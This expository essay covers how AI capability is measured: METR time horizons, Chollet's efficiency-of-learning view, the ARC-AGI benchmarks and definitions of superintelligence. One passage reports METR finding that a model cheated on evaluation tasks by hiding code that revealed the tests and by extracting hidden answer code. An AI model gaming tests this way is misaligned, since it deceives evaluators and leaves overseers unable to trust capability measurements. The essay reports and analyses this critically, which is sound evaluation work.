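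The time limit also doesn't count the time people spent preparing. A chess grandmaster who looks at a position for one second draws on years of practice, so some one-second tasks are much harder than most one-hour ones. A fairer comparison might use people who have the general skills for a task but have never seen it before.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, made task length something that evaluators could measure. They defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR has used the method ever since, in four steps:

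1. Collect tasks. The current suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and an automatic way to score the result, and can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.
2. Time people on them. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it's a two-hour task.
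3. Run the agent several times on each task and check the runs for cheating. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original study, compared with six now.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon, where the same curve crosses 80 per cent, is *h* divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. With a 50 per cent horizon of four hours, the 80 per cent horizon is one hour if *β* is 1 and 15 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

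A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. People often mistake this for the time the agent spends working, but agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The "50 per cent" is the agent's success rate, not a percentile rank among people.

A system with an eight-hour horizon also falls far short of Ngo's eight-hour AGI. Ngo compares the quality of results produced in a fixed time, while METR sets a standard for the result and records how long people take to reach it. METR's suite also covers only a few fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a looser version of the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude,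 so a system might complete day-long tasks in one field but only tasks of a few minutes in another.

The human times have weaknesses too. They exclude failed attempts, so a task that three out of four experts fail can have the same length as one that everybody completes. The people METR hires are also new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

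### Horizons beyond the end of the suite

METR (2026) revised its suite in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and then tested several models again.

| Model | Horizon on the original suite (minutes) | Horizon on the revised suite (minutes) | Confidence interval on the revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
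| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's measured horizon was 55 per cent longer on the revised task suite than on the original, though the model had not changed. METR attributes such differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The revision also made progress since 2024 appear faster, reducing the estimated doubling time for horizons from 109 days to 89. In March, METR corrected a calculation error that affected these measurements, so the values in the table are slightly out of date.

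The intervals are wide enough to make it hard to tell whether a model has met a threshold. If "can do a day's work" meant a horizon of eight hours, Claude Opus 4.5 might have been well short of it or well past it.

Newer models then reached the limit of what the suite can measure. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours but says the figure is probably noisy. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and added a notice that its suite can't reliably measure anything longer. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

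In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

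METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as failures lowers the estimate and may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes raises the estimate but gives the model credit for work it didn't do. If a capability threshold were set at 40 hours, this choice would determine whether the model met it. The rate of cheating may also depend on the instructions in the harness, so another evaluator might get a different estimate for the same model.

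METR has since widened its tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse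 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A constant chance of failure

If agents fail at a constant rate, evaluators could measure one horizon and calculate all the others. This idea is associated with Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. It treats an agent like a radioactive atom, which has the same chance of decaying in every minute that it has survived so far. With a 50 per cent horizon of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

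$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

A task twice as long as the horizon would have a 25 per cent chance of success, and one three times as long 12.5 per cent. The chance would be 80 per cent for a task about 0.32 times as long as the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

The constant-failure model fits the other AI models less badly, but it errs in the same direction for all of them. The figures for o3 and GPT-5, and the 80 per cent horizon for Claude Opus 4, come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results.

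| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 28 | 20 | 0.23 |
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 | 0.09 |

Each measurement is uncertain, and all four models did largely the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. OpenAI's data on real work provide a separate check. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its length would square their chance of success. In October, agents succeeded at 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which predicts about 21 per cent for the four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they succeeded at 35 per cent. In March, they succeeded at 13 per cent of the longer tasks, compared with a prediction of about 5 per cent.

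In both cases, success falls more gradually with length than the theory predicts, likely because the suite mixes different kinds of task. Suppose the agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 1,000 minutes on half of the tasks and 50 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each half. Overall, its 50 per cent horizon is about 162 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 34, a ratio of 0.21, which is close to the measured ratio for o3. The theory may therefore hold for each kind of task but not for the suite as a whole. The tasks also divide into those GPT-5 always completes and those it never completes, which is further evidence of a mixture.

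The choice of curve matters most at the extremes. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a 10 per cent chance of success on a 16-hour task, while a logistic curve through METR's two measured horizons gives about 33 per cent. The 99 per cent horizon would be about four minutes at a constant failure rate and about seven seconds on the logistic curve. Neither of these horizons is reliable, and METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

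### Half the time

An obvious objection to a 50 per cent horizon is that few employers want someone who fails at half of their assignments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* responds that the chart has the same exponential shape at an 80 per cent success rate. METR also says this and expects the pattern to continue at higher success rates.

This is a good reply if the question is how fast AI is improving, at least over a few years. Over shorter periods, the two horizons can grow at different rates. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon more than tripled, while the 80 per cent horizon rose by only about a third, from 20 to 27 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon then partly caught up, reaching about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview.

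The reply is much weaker as an answer to whether a system has crossed a threshold, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons can grow at the same rate and still be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon was nearly 11 times its 80 per cent horizon. If horizons double every four months, the 80 per cent horizon would take more than a year to grow that much.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Using the companies' own data on real work, he finds that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

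Part of this gap comes from different ways of measuring time. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might do one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people who set its official length, which could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The rest is more plausibly due to the messiness of real work, where instructions are vague and no program can check the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI capabilities.

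Still, an agent that fails half the time can be very useful if someone can check its work quickly. For a five-hour task that takes half an hour to check, a person who tries the agent first spends half an hour on checking and, half the time, another five hours on doing the task. The average is three hours instead of five. In general, if the task takes a person time *T* and the check takes time *c*, trying the agent first saves time whenever

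$$p > \frac{c}{T}$$

In this example, a success rate of just over 10 per cent would be enough. The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that failures do no damage before they are caught, whereas the AI accountant's failures would. A 50 per cent horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to where agents can help people, but not to where they can work alone.

### A success rate for each stage

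The Levels of AGI paper doesn't set a success rate for any of its stages. A fixed rate for each stage, such as 50 per cent for human-level and 90 per cent for expert, wouldn't make sense because people's own success rates vary too much from task to task. Hardly anyone fails half the time at copying a phone number, so 50 per cent would be far too low for that task. Good scientists may fail at most of their ambitious projects, so a 50 per cent success rate on those could be superhuman.

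Basing the required completion rates on human performance would be more consistent, since the percentiles are already based on it. If the median skilled adult completes 70 per cent of some set of half-day tasks, a human-level system should complete at least 70 per cent of them. If the adult at the 90th percentile completes 90 per cent, an expert-level system should complete at least that many. The limit on serious failures would be based on how often those adults fail seriously.

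METR's data can't supply these rates directly, because its horizons use only the times of people who succeeded. Collecting better data would be expensive. Testing 100 skilled adults on 20 half-day tasks each, for example, would take 1,000 working days. Even if everyone had the same 80 per cent chance of completing any task, luck would give them different scores. The median would be about 16 tasks, the 90th percentile 18 and the 99th percentile 20. An evaluator could easily mistake this spread for a real difference in ability, and then require a system to complete all 20 tasks to count as exceptional.

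Giving each person more tasks would reduce the effect of luck, but each extra half-day task would add 50 working days. For tasks that take days or weeks, evaluators can probably measure only how often skilled people succeed as a group. That group rate is usable for the human-level stage, but separate rates for expert and exceptional systems are realistic only for much shorter tasks.

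## Adaptation: learning tasks that are new

A high success rate doesn't show whether a system already knew how to do a task or worked it out during the test. This matters less with people. An accountant had to learn accounting, so her skill is also evidence that she can learn. But a program can have the same skill because an engineer wrote it in, or because it had far more practice than any person could get.

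Adaptation means learning to do a task one was not prepared for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that was very good at one form of the video game Dota 2 but poor at adaptation. It beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, while a person with 10,000 hours of practice has played for a little over one year. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

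### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as how efficiently it learns new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the test goes beyond its training. To make this exact, he imagines the shortest possible program that does a task well enough, and measures three things against its length:

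- Priors, *P*, are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. A system that starts with the whole solution has a *P* of 1.
- Experience, *E*, is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing. A slow learner that needs the same lesson several times gets charged for each one, so *E* can exceed 1.
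- Generalisation difficulty, *G*, is the share of the program that is still missing when one combines the system's initial state with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. If practice covers everything in the test, *G* is 0.

In simplified form, the intelligence of a system is then

$$I = \text{average over tasks of}\;\; w\,S\,\frac{G}{P+E}$$

where *S* is the level of skill required and *w* is the value placed on reaching it. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through, so a system that only sometimes learns a task gets a lower score.

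Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same standard, with *P* at 0.1 and *G* at 0.4 for both. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 1.5. The fraction is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1 for the first system and 0.4/(0.1 + 1.5) = 0.25 for the second. The first is four times as intelligent on this task, although both would score the same on a test of the finished skill.

Nobody can calculate *I* for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and says that other definitions may be valid too.

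The percentile levels in the Levels of AGI paper measure only performance. Two systems at the 90th percentile on most tasks are both expert, even if one needed a thousand times as much practice. This is reasonable for many purposes, such as choosing a surgeon, where skill matters more than how quickly it was learned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

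Chollet's definition also takes performance into account. He would compare how efficiently two systems learn only if both can reach the same level of skill, so he would not rate a quick learner that never gets beyond mediocre work above a slower one that does.

### A full library and a forgetful learner

Imagine a machine with a finished program for each of the 14,000 work skills in the European database mentioned earlier. Every program performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the machine cannot learn anything else. If those skills are the task list, the percentile rule rates the machine exceptional. Chollet's formula gives it zero, because it starts with every solution, which makes *P* equal to 1 and *G* equal to 0 for every task.

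Neither verdict is quite satisfying. Zero seems a strange score for a machine that could do an enormous amount of paid work, but "exceptional general intelligence" doesn't fit one that can't learn to fill in a new form. The machine would also lose that rating as tasks changed. If new tasks replace 5 per cent of the remaining old ones each year, it can do about 86 per cent of the current list after three years and less than half after 14. With a required share, *q*, of 90 per cent, it would lose its rating in the third year. Its developers could keep adding programs, but then they would be doing the learning instead of the machine.

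A machine that learned any one-hour skill to an expert standard but forgot everything at midnight would look very capable in a single session. Chollet's formula would not penalise the forgetting, because he assumes for simplicity that a system starts each new task with a blank state. He adds that one could extend the formula to lifelong learning.

In a job that needs six such skills, the forgetful learner would spend six hours every morning relearning them. It could still adapt to new tasks, but it could never learn anything that takes more than a day, such as a language or the habits of a difficult client.

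### What the ARC-AGI tests ask

Chollet also published a set of puzzles meant to measure the ability to learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) covers the later versions.

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
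| Task | Infer a rule from about three examples and apply it | The same, with several rules or steps to combine | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions |
| Typical time for people | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 7 minutes per attempt |
| Score | Share of puzzles solved | Share of puzzles solved | Levels completed and actions used, compared with people |

In ARC-AGI-1, each example is a pair of coloured grids related by a rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three tries to draw the matching answer exactly. The puzzles require only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people have from very early in life, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to count small numbers. This keeps *P* similar for people and machines. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits *E*, and developers never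 see the puzzles used for official scores.

These controls eventually weakened. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number code for ARC's colours in its reasoning, though the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on that data.

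ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal, whereas the first two versions tested static reasoning, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo and clicking on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

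### Scoring against people

A level's score depends on how many actions a system takes, *a*, compared with the human baseline, *h*:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\;\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. Extra credit for a very efficient level can make up for a slow one, but a system that completes only the first four levels can't score more than 10/15, or about 67 per cent, for the game.

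The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, paying them at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they finished. Ten people attempted each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games refers to this threshold, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100 per cent.

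The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If all ten people complete a level, the baseline is the sixth-lowest count. If only two do, it is the higher of their counts, which is still better than the results of the eight who did not finish. The baseline therefore varies from about the middle of the sample to the top fifth.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games, which could help explain how people learn. The study concentrates on people who succeed, since participants had to beat a practice game within ten minutes to enter the main study, and the analysis uses 144 completed games.

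### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

At the release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games, which developers cannot see in advance. With five levels per game, a system would get about this score by completing only the first level in four of the 55 games at human pace.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same set with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In this harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored as much as 99.9 per cent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

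| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Provider Adapter raises Astra's score by more than 60 points even when reasoning is switched off and there is presumably no hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

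Astra scores far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, both with the Standard harness and with better memory settings, so TNW's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right. TNW correctly objects to the widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which it had made itself, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. But Sol's score is still far below 99.9 per cent with the better memory settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on Sol, and three times 7.8 is about 23.

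The Standard result is better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal setup. The Provider Adapter result is arguably closer to the human test, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. Unlike some harnesses, the Provider Adapter contains no strategies for particular games. One harness that does, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

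With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

In another test, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols. This closely resembles Chollet's distinction between a skill and the ability to acquire one, because each program can play only its own game and adapting means writing the right program for an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize doesn't treat this version of the test as a fair comparison with people, who had no such tools.

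The main results show that Astra can learn small, unfamiliar games from very little experience of them. They leave *P* mostly unknown, because developers had public examples for months and could have trained models on thousands of imitations. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Counting actions also leaves out how much the model costs to run. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while people received about $13 per attempt before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Learning to manage a team or run a laboratory is much more open-ended and less predictable.

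OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, though users also reported faults. The gain over GPT-6 Astra is a tenth of a point if this run used the Provider Adapter, or a much more interesting 37 points if it used the Standard harness. Either way, the test can no longer measure improvement under the conditions that produced the perfect score.

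### Learning that lasts

A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to remember lessons from one level to the next, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the player still remembers them a week later. Learning that persists and builds up over time is called continual learning, and it is a large part of why an employee is more valuable after a year than on the first day. Goertzel and Pennachin's early description of AGI required learning but didn't specify how long it had to last.

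Hendrycks and colleagues divide lasting memory, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, into three parts. Associative memory includes learning a procedure and carrying it out later when someone names it, or continuing to follow a user's correction without a reminder. Meaningful memory covers the gist of stories and films, and what happened where and when. Verbatim memory means exactly reproducing a short text, a set of items or a design after a delay.

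Most of these tasks test whether a system retains information, which is different from getting better at something. A system could remember every word of last month's negotiations and still negotiate just as badly. Burnell and colleagues list learning and memory as separate faculties. They also found a gap in benchmarks for learning, which ARC-AGI-3 only partly fills because it tests learning within a single session.

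Evaluators could extend the test by bringing players back to see how much of their learning lasts. Suppose a player needs 200 actions to finish a game the first time, and someone who fully understands the game needs 80. The player used the other 120 to learn the game. If the player returns after a week and needs 92 actions, they have avoided 108 of those 120, so 90 per cent of the learning has lasted. A player who had forgotten everything would need about 200 again. A second test could use a new game with similar rules, to see whether the earlier experience helps.

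It is less clear whether a system should pass if it remembers by reading its own notes. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system achieves, not how it does so, and would test it with its built-in tools, so a system with a good notebook could pass. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some workarounds for missing memory as contortions that hide a weakness. A delayed test would settle part of this disagreement, because a notebook that works as well as memory should produce the same results.

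There are reasons to doubt that it would. Notes preserve facts better than skills, such as playing the violin. Astra's results also suggest that choosing what to write down is hard. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it relied on its own notes and 98.6 per cent with the fuller record, although each game is short.

### Adaptation as part of breadth

A definition that already requires a wide range of tasks may not need a separate requirement to adapt. People constantly face tasks that did not exist when they trained, such as using new software, applying new laws and working with new colleagues. No set of ready-made skills can cover them all, so a system that matches people across an open-ended range of tasks must be able to learn. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) makes the related point that a more efficient learner can acquire a wider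 range of skills, which makes generality a matter of degree. A separate condition might also count the same weakness twice, since a poor learner would already fail the tasks that require learning.

This argument applies to an open-ended range of tasks, but evaluators can test only a finite list. If a person does well on fifty varied tasks, evaluators can reasonably expect decent results on a fifty-first, because the person probably learned the others with the same general abilities. Chollet objects that this inference fails for machines. People use planning and several kinds of learning to play chess well, and researchers once assumed that a chess program would need these abilities too. Deep Blue beat the world champion without them, and it could do little besides play chess.

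Learning is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, so a system could fail it completely and still pass if the rule for combining results requires only nine out of ten. A test of breadth guarantees adaptation only if learning tasks make up enough of the list that a system can't pass without succeeding at some of them.

A separate condition therefore seems worth having in practice, even if a perfect measure of breadth would make it redundant. At each stage, some of the tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, and the system should reach the required level with a limited amount of experience. The limit could be based on how much experience people new to the task need. A human-level system would need no more than the median learner, and an expert-level system no more than the best 10 per cent of learners.

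The limit on experience should be strictest where practice is expensive or dangerous, and some tasks don't need a strict limit. If a system needs 500 attempts to learn a spreadsheet function and can make them in a minute on a copy of the file, few employers would care that a person needs only five. They would care if each attempt involved a real patient or a real customer's money.

How long a system needs to remember what it learns could also depend on the tasks. A system that works on month-long projects has to retain what it learns for a month, so a test with long enough tasks measures some lasting memory. But measuring what the system carries over to the next project requires repeated tests over time.

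There is not yet enough human data to set the higher stages. ARC-AGI-3 has ten players per game, which is enough for a rough comparison with the middle of the group but too few to locate the 90th or 99th percentile of learners. On that rough comparison, Astra is at least human-level at learning these games.

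## Where superhuman general intelligence begins

A system that outperforms every human has no higher percentile to reach, so the top stage needs another kind of definition. People use "superhuman" in at least four senses, and a system can be superhuman in one sense but not the others.

| Sense of "superhuman" | Example | What an evaluator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the typical person | A chess program that beats most adults | It beats the median of a sample |
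| Better than every individual | A chess program that beats the world champion | It beats the best person at the task |
| Better than large organised groups | A system that designs better airliners than any manufacturer | It beats the best that a group can do |
| Able to do what no human can | A program that reads thoughts from brain signals | People cannot do the task at all |

A system that beats the typical person is little more than human-level. Doing something no human can do isn't enough to make a system's general intelligence superhuman either, because narrow machines have long done such things. A radio, for instance, picks up signals that nobody can hear, and it isn't intelligent.

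Morris and colleagues call a system "superhuman", their top level, if it "outperforms 100% of humans", meaning every individual. A system that does so over a wide range of tasks is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). They add that an ASI might also have skills that people lack, such as decoding thoughts or communicating with animals by analysing their calls. These skills count as superhuman because a system that can do something no human can do outperforms all humans at it.

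AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, shows why breadth has to be part of the definition. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues rate it as superhuman because it does this better than the world's top scientists. But it can't decide which protein is worth studying, plan an experiment or write up the results. On a list of 1,000 cognitive tasks, it would be the best in the world at one, or 0.1 per cent, and improving its predictions would not change that share.

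The top level can be hard to assign even for a narrow system. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as superhuman in its single domain. Morris and colleagues put it one level lower, at exceptional. Legg and Dafoe co-authored both papers.

"Better than every individual" is also ambiguous for a general system. Suppose a system is second-best in the world at each of the 1,000 tasks, behind a different person each time. It isn't superhuman at any of them, yet no human comes close to matching it overall. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI as they define them.

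### Individuals or organisations

Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean the human-level stage, but they set a higher threshold for ASI than Morris and colleagues do. By Genewein and colleagues' definition, an ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They chose groups because a single AI system may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a collective.

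To make this concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The group can recruit from all of humanity, and if one brilliant person would do better alone, the system must beat that person's result instead. A system that passes this test on a task should therefore also outperform every individual at it.

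Like any human baseline, this one needs a date, because the bar would otherwise rise as people's tools improve. A group allowed to use any technology could even build an ASI and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues think ten years of work starting in 2010 would not be enough to do this.

However, nobody can run this comparison. If the group has 20,000 experts, each task would take 200,000 years of work and cost £20 billion at £100,000 per expert per year. The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues accept that their definition would be completely impractical as a benchmark. The definition describes roughly how capable an ASI would be, but evaluators would have to estimate what the human group could have done.

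A stricter version could require the system to finish perhaps ten times faster than the group, in one year instead of ten. This would exclude a system only slightly better than a large organisation. It would also exclude systems for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, because some work can't go faster however clever the worker is. No system can finish a medical trial in one year if the trial has to follow patients for five.

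Another possible test is whether a system gets better results working with experts than working alone. If the experts no longer help at any task, people have become obsolete as contributors. Evaluators could run this test with people available now, without imagining a group from 2010.

In some ways this is a harder test than outperforming people. Suppose a system gets 2 per cent of diagnoses wrong and a doctor gets 10 per cent wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 0.2 per cent of cases. The doctor can therefore help a system that makes a fifth as many mistakes, as long as there is a way to tell who is right when they disagree. But if the doctor often overrules the system when it is right, the pair may do worse than the system alone, and the doctor will look obsolete when the procedure is at fault.

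### A million copies

A million copies of a human-level system might together already be superhuman, even if each copy works at human speed and is about as good as the median skilled adult at most tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which help to show what the copies could and couldn't do.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, as EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* summarises Bostrom's definition. A million copies could write a million separate essays in the time that one person takes to write one. They would have much less of an advantage on a single project in which some steps have to wait for others. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and the copies can divide the rest perfectly, then *N* copies are faster than one by a factor of

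$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{N}}$$

If a tenth of the work on a project is sequential, a million human-speed copies of a system finish it just under ten times as fast as one copy. A speed superintelligence running at 1,000 times human speed would finish it 1,000 times as fast, so the million copies are no substitute for it on this kind of project.

EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A million copies are an obvious candidate. They could work day and night, putting in as many hours as nearly five million full-time employees, or 200,000 years of human work in about two weeks. However, they would work at the level of median professionals, not of the experts in Genewein and colleagues' group.

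A group's capability depends on more than its hours of work. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving some problem. If their attempts are independent, at least one of the million copies will almost certainly succeed. But if they all share a blind spot, they may all fail, as GPT-5 did on every run of about a third of METR's longer tasks. Human groups benefit from members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how much groups of copies can benefit in the same way, even with different instructions. Today's AI groups often gain more from dividing up the work than from specialising.

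Adding researchers may also bring diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, makes the more extreme claim that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the organisation of science, because scientists can read only a tiny share of what their colleagues publish. Another commenter replies that earlier scientists made the easiest discoveries.

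Both explanations fit the falling numbers, but they have different implications for AI. AI copies that can quickly share what they learn might avoid much of the organisational problem, but they would still face the harder discoveries. The commenter's figures are weak evidence in any case, because they come from lists of advances that people recognised as important, and such lists may include only a limited number of entries per decade.

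A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals. A million chimpanzees working together could not prove a theorem, and a million copies of a human-level mind might be equally unable to work with an idea that no single copy can grasp. If a task would take people a billion years with pen and paper, they can't do it in practice. This answers the objection that people can, in principle, work through any computer program by hand, so a quality superintelligence is only a very fast version of a person.

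A company can design an airliner even though no single engineer understands every part of it. Similarly, a million copies could do things that none of them could do alone, provided that the problem splits into parts that each copy can understand. They look most like a collective superintelligence, but only on such problems.

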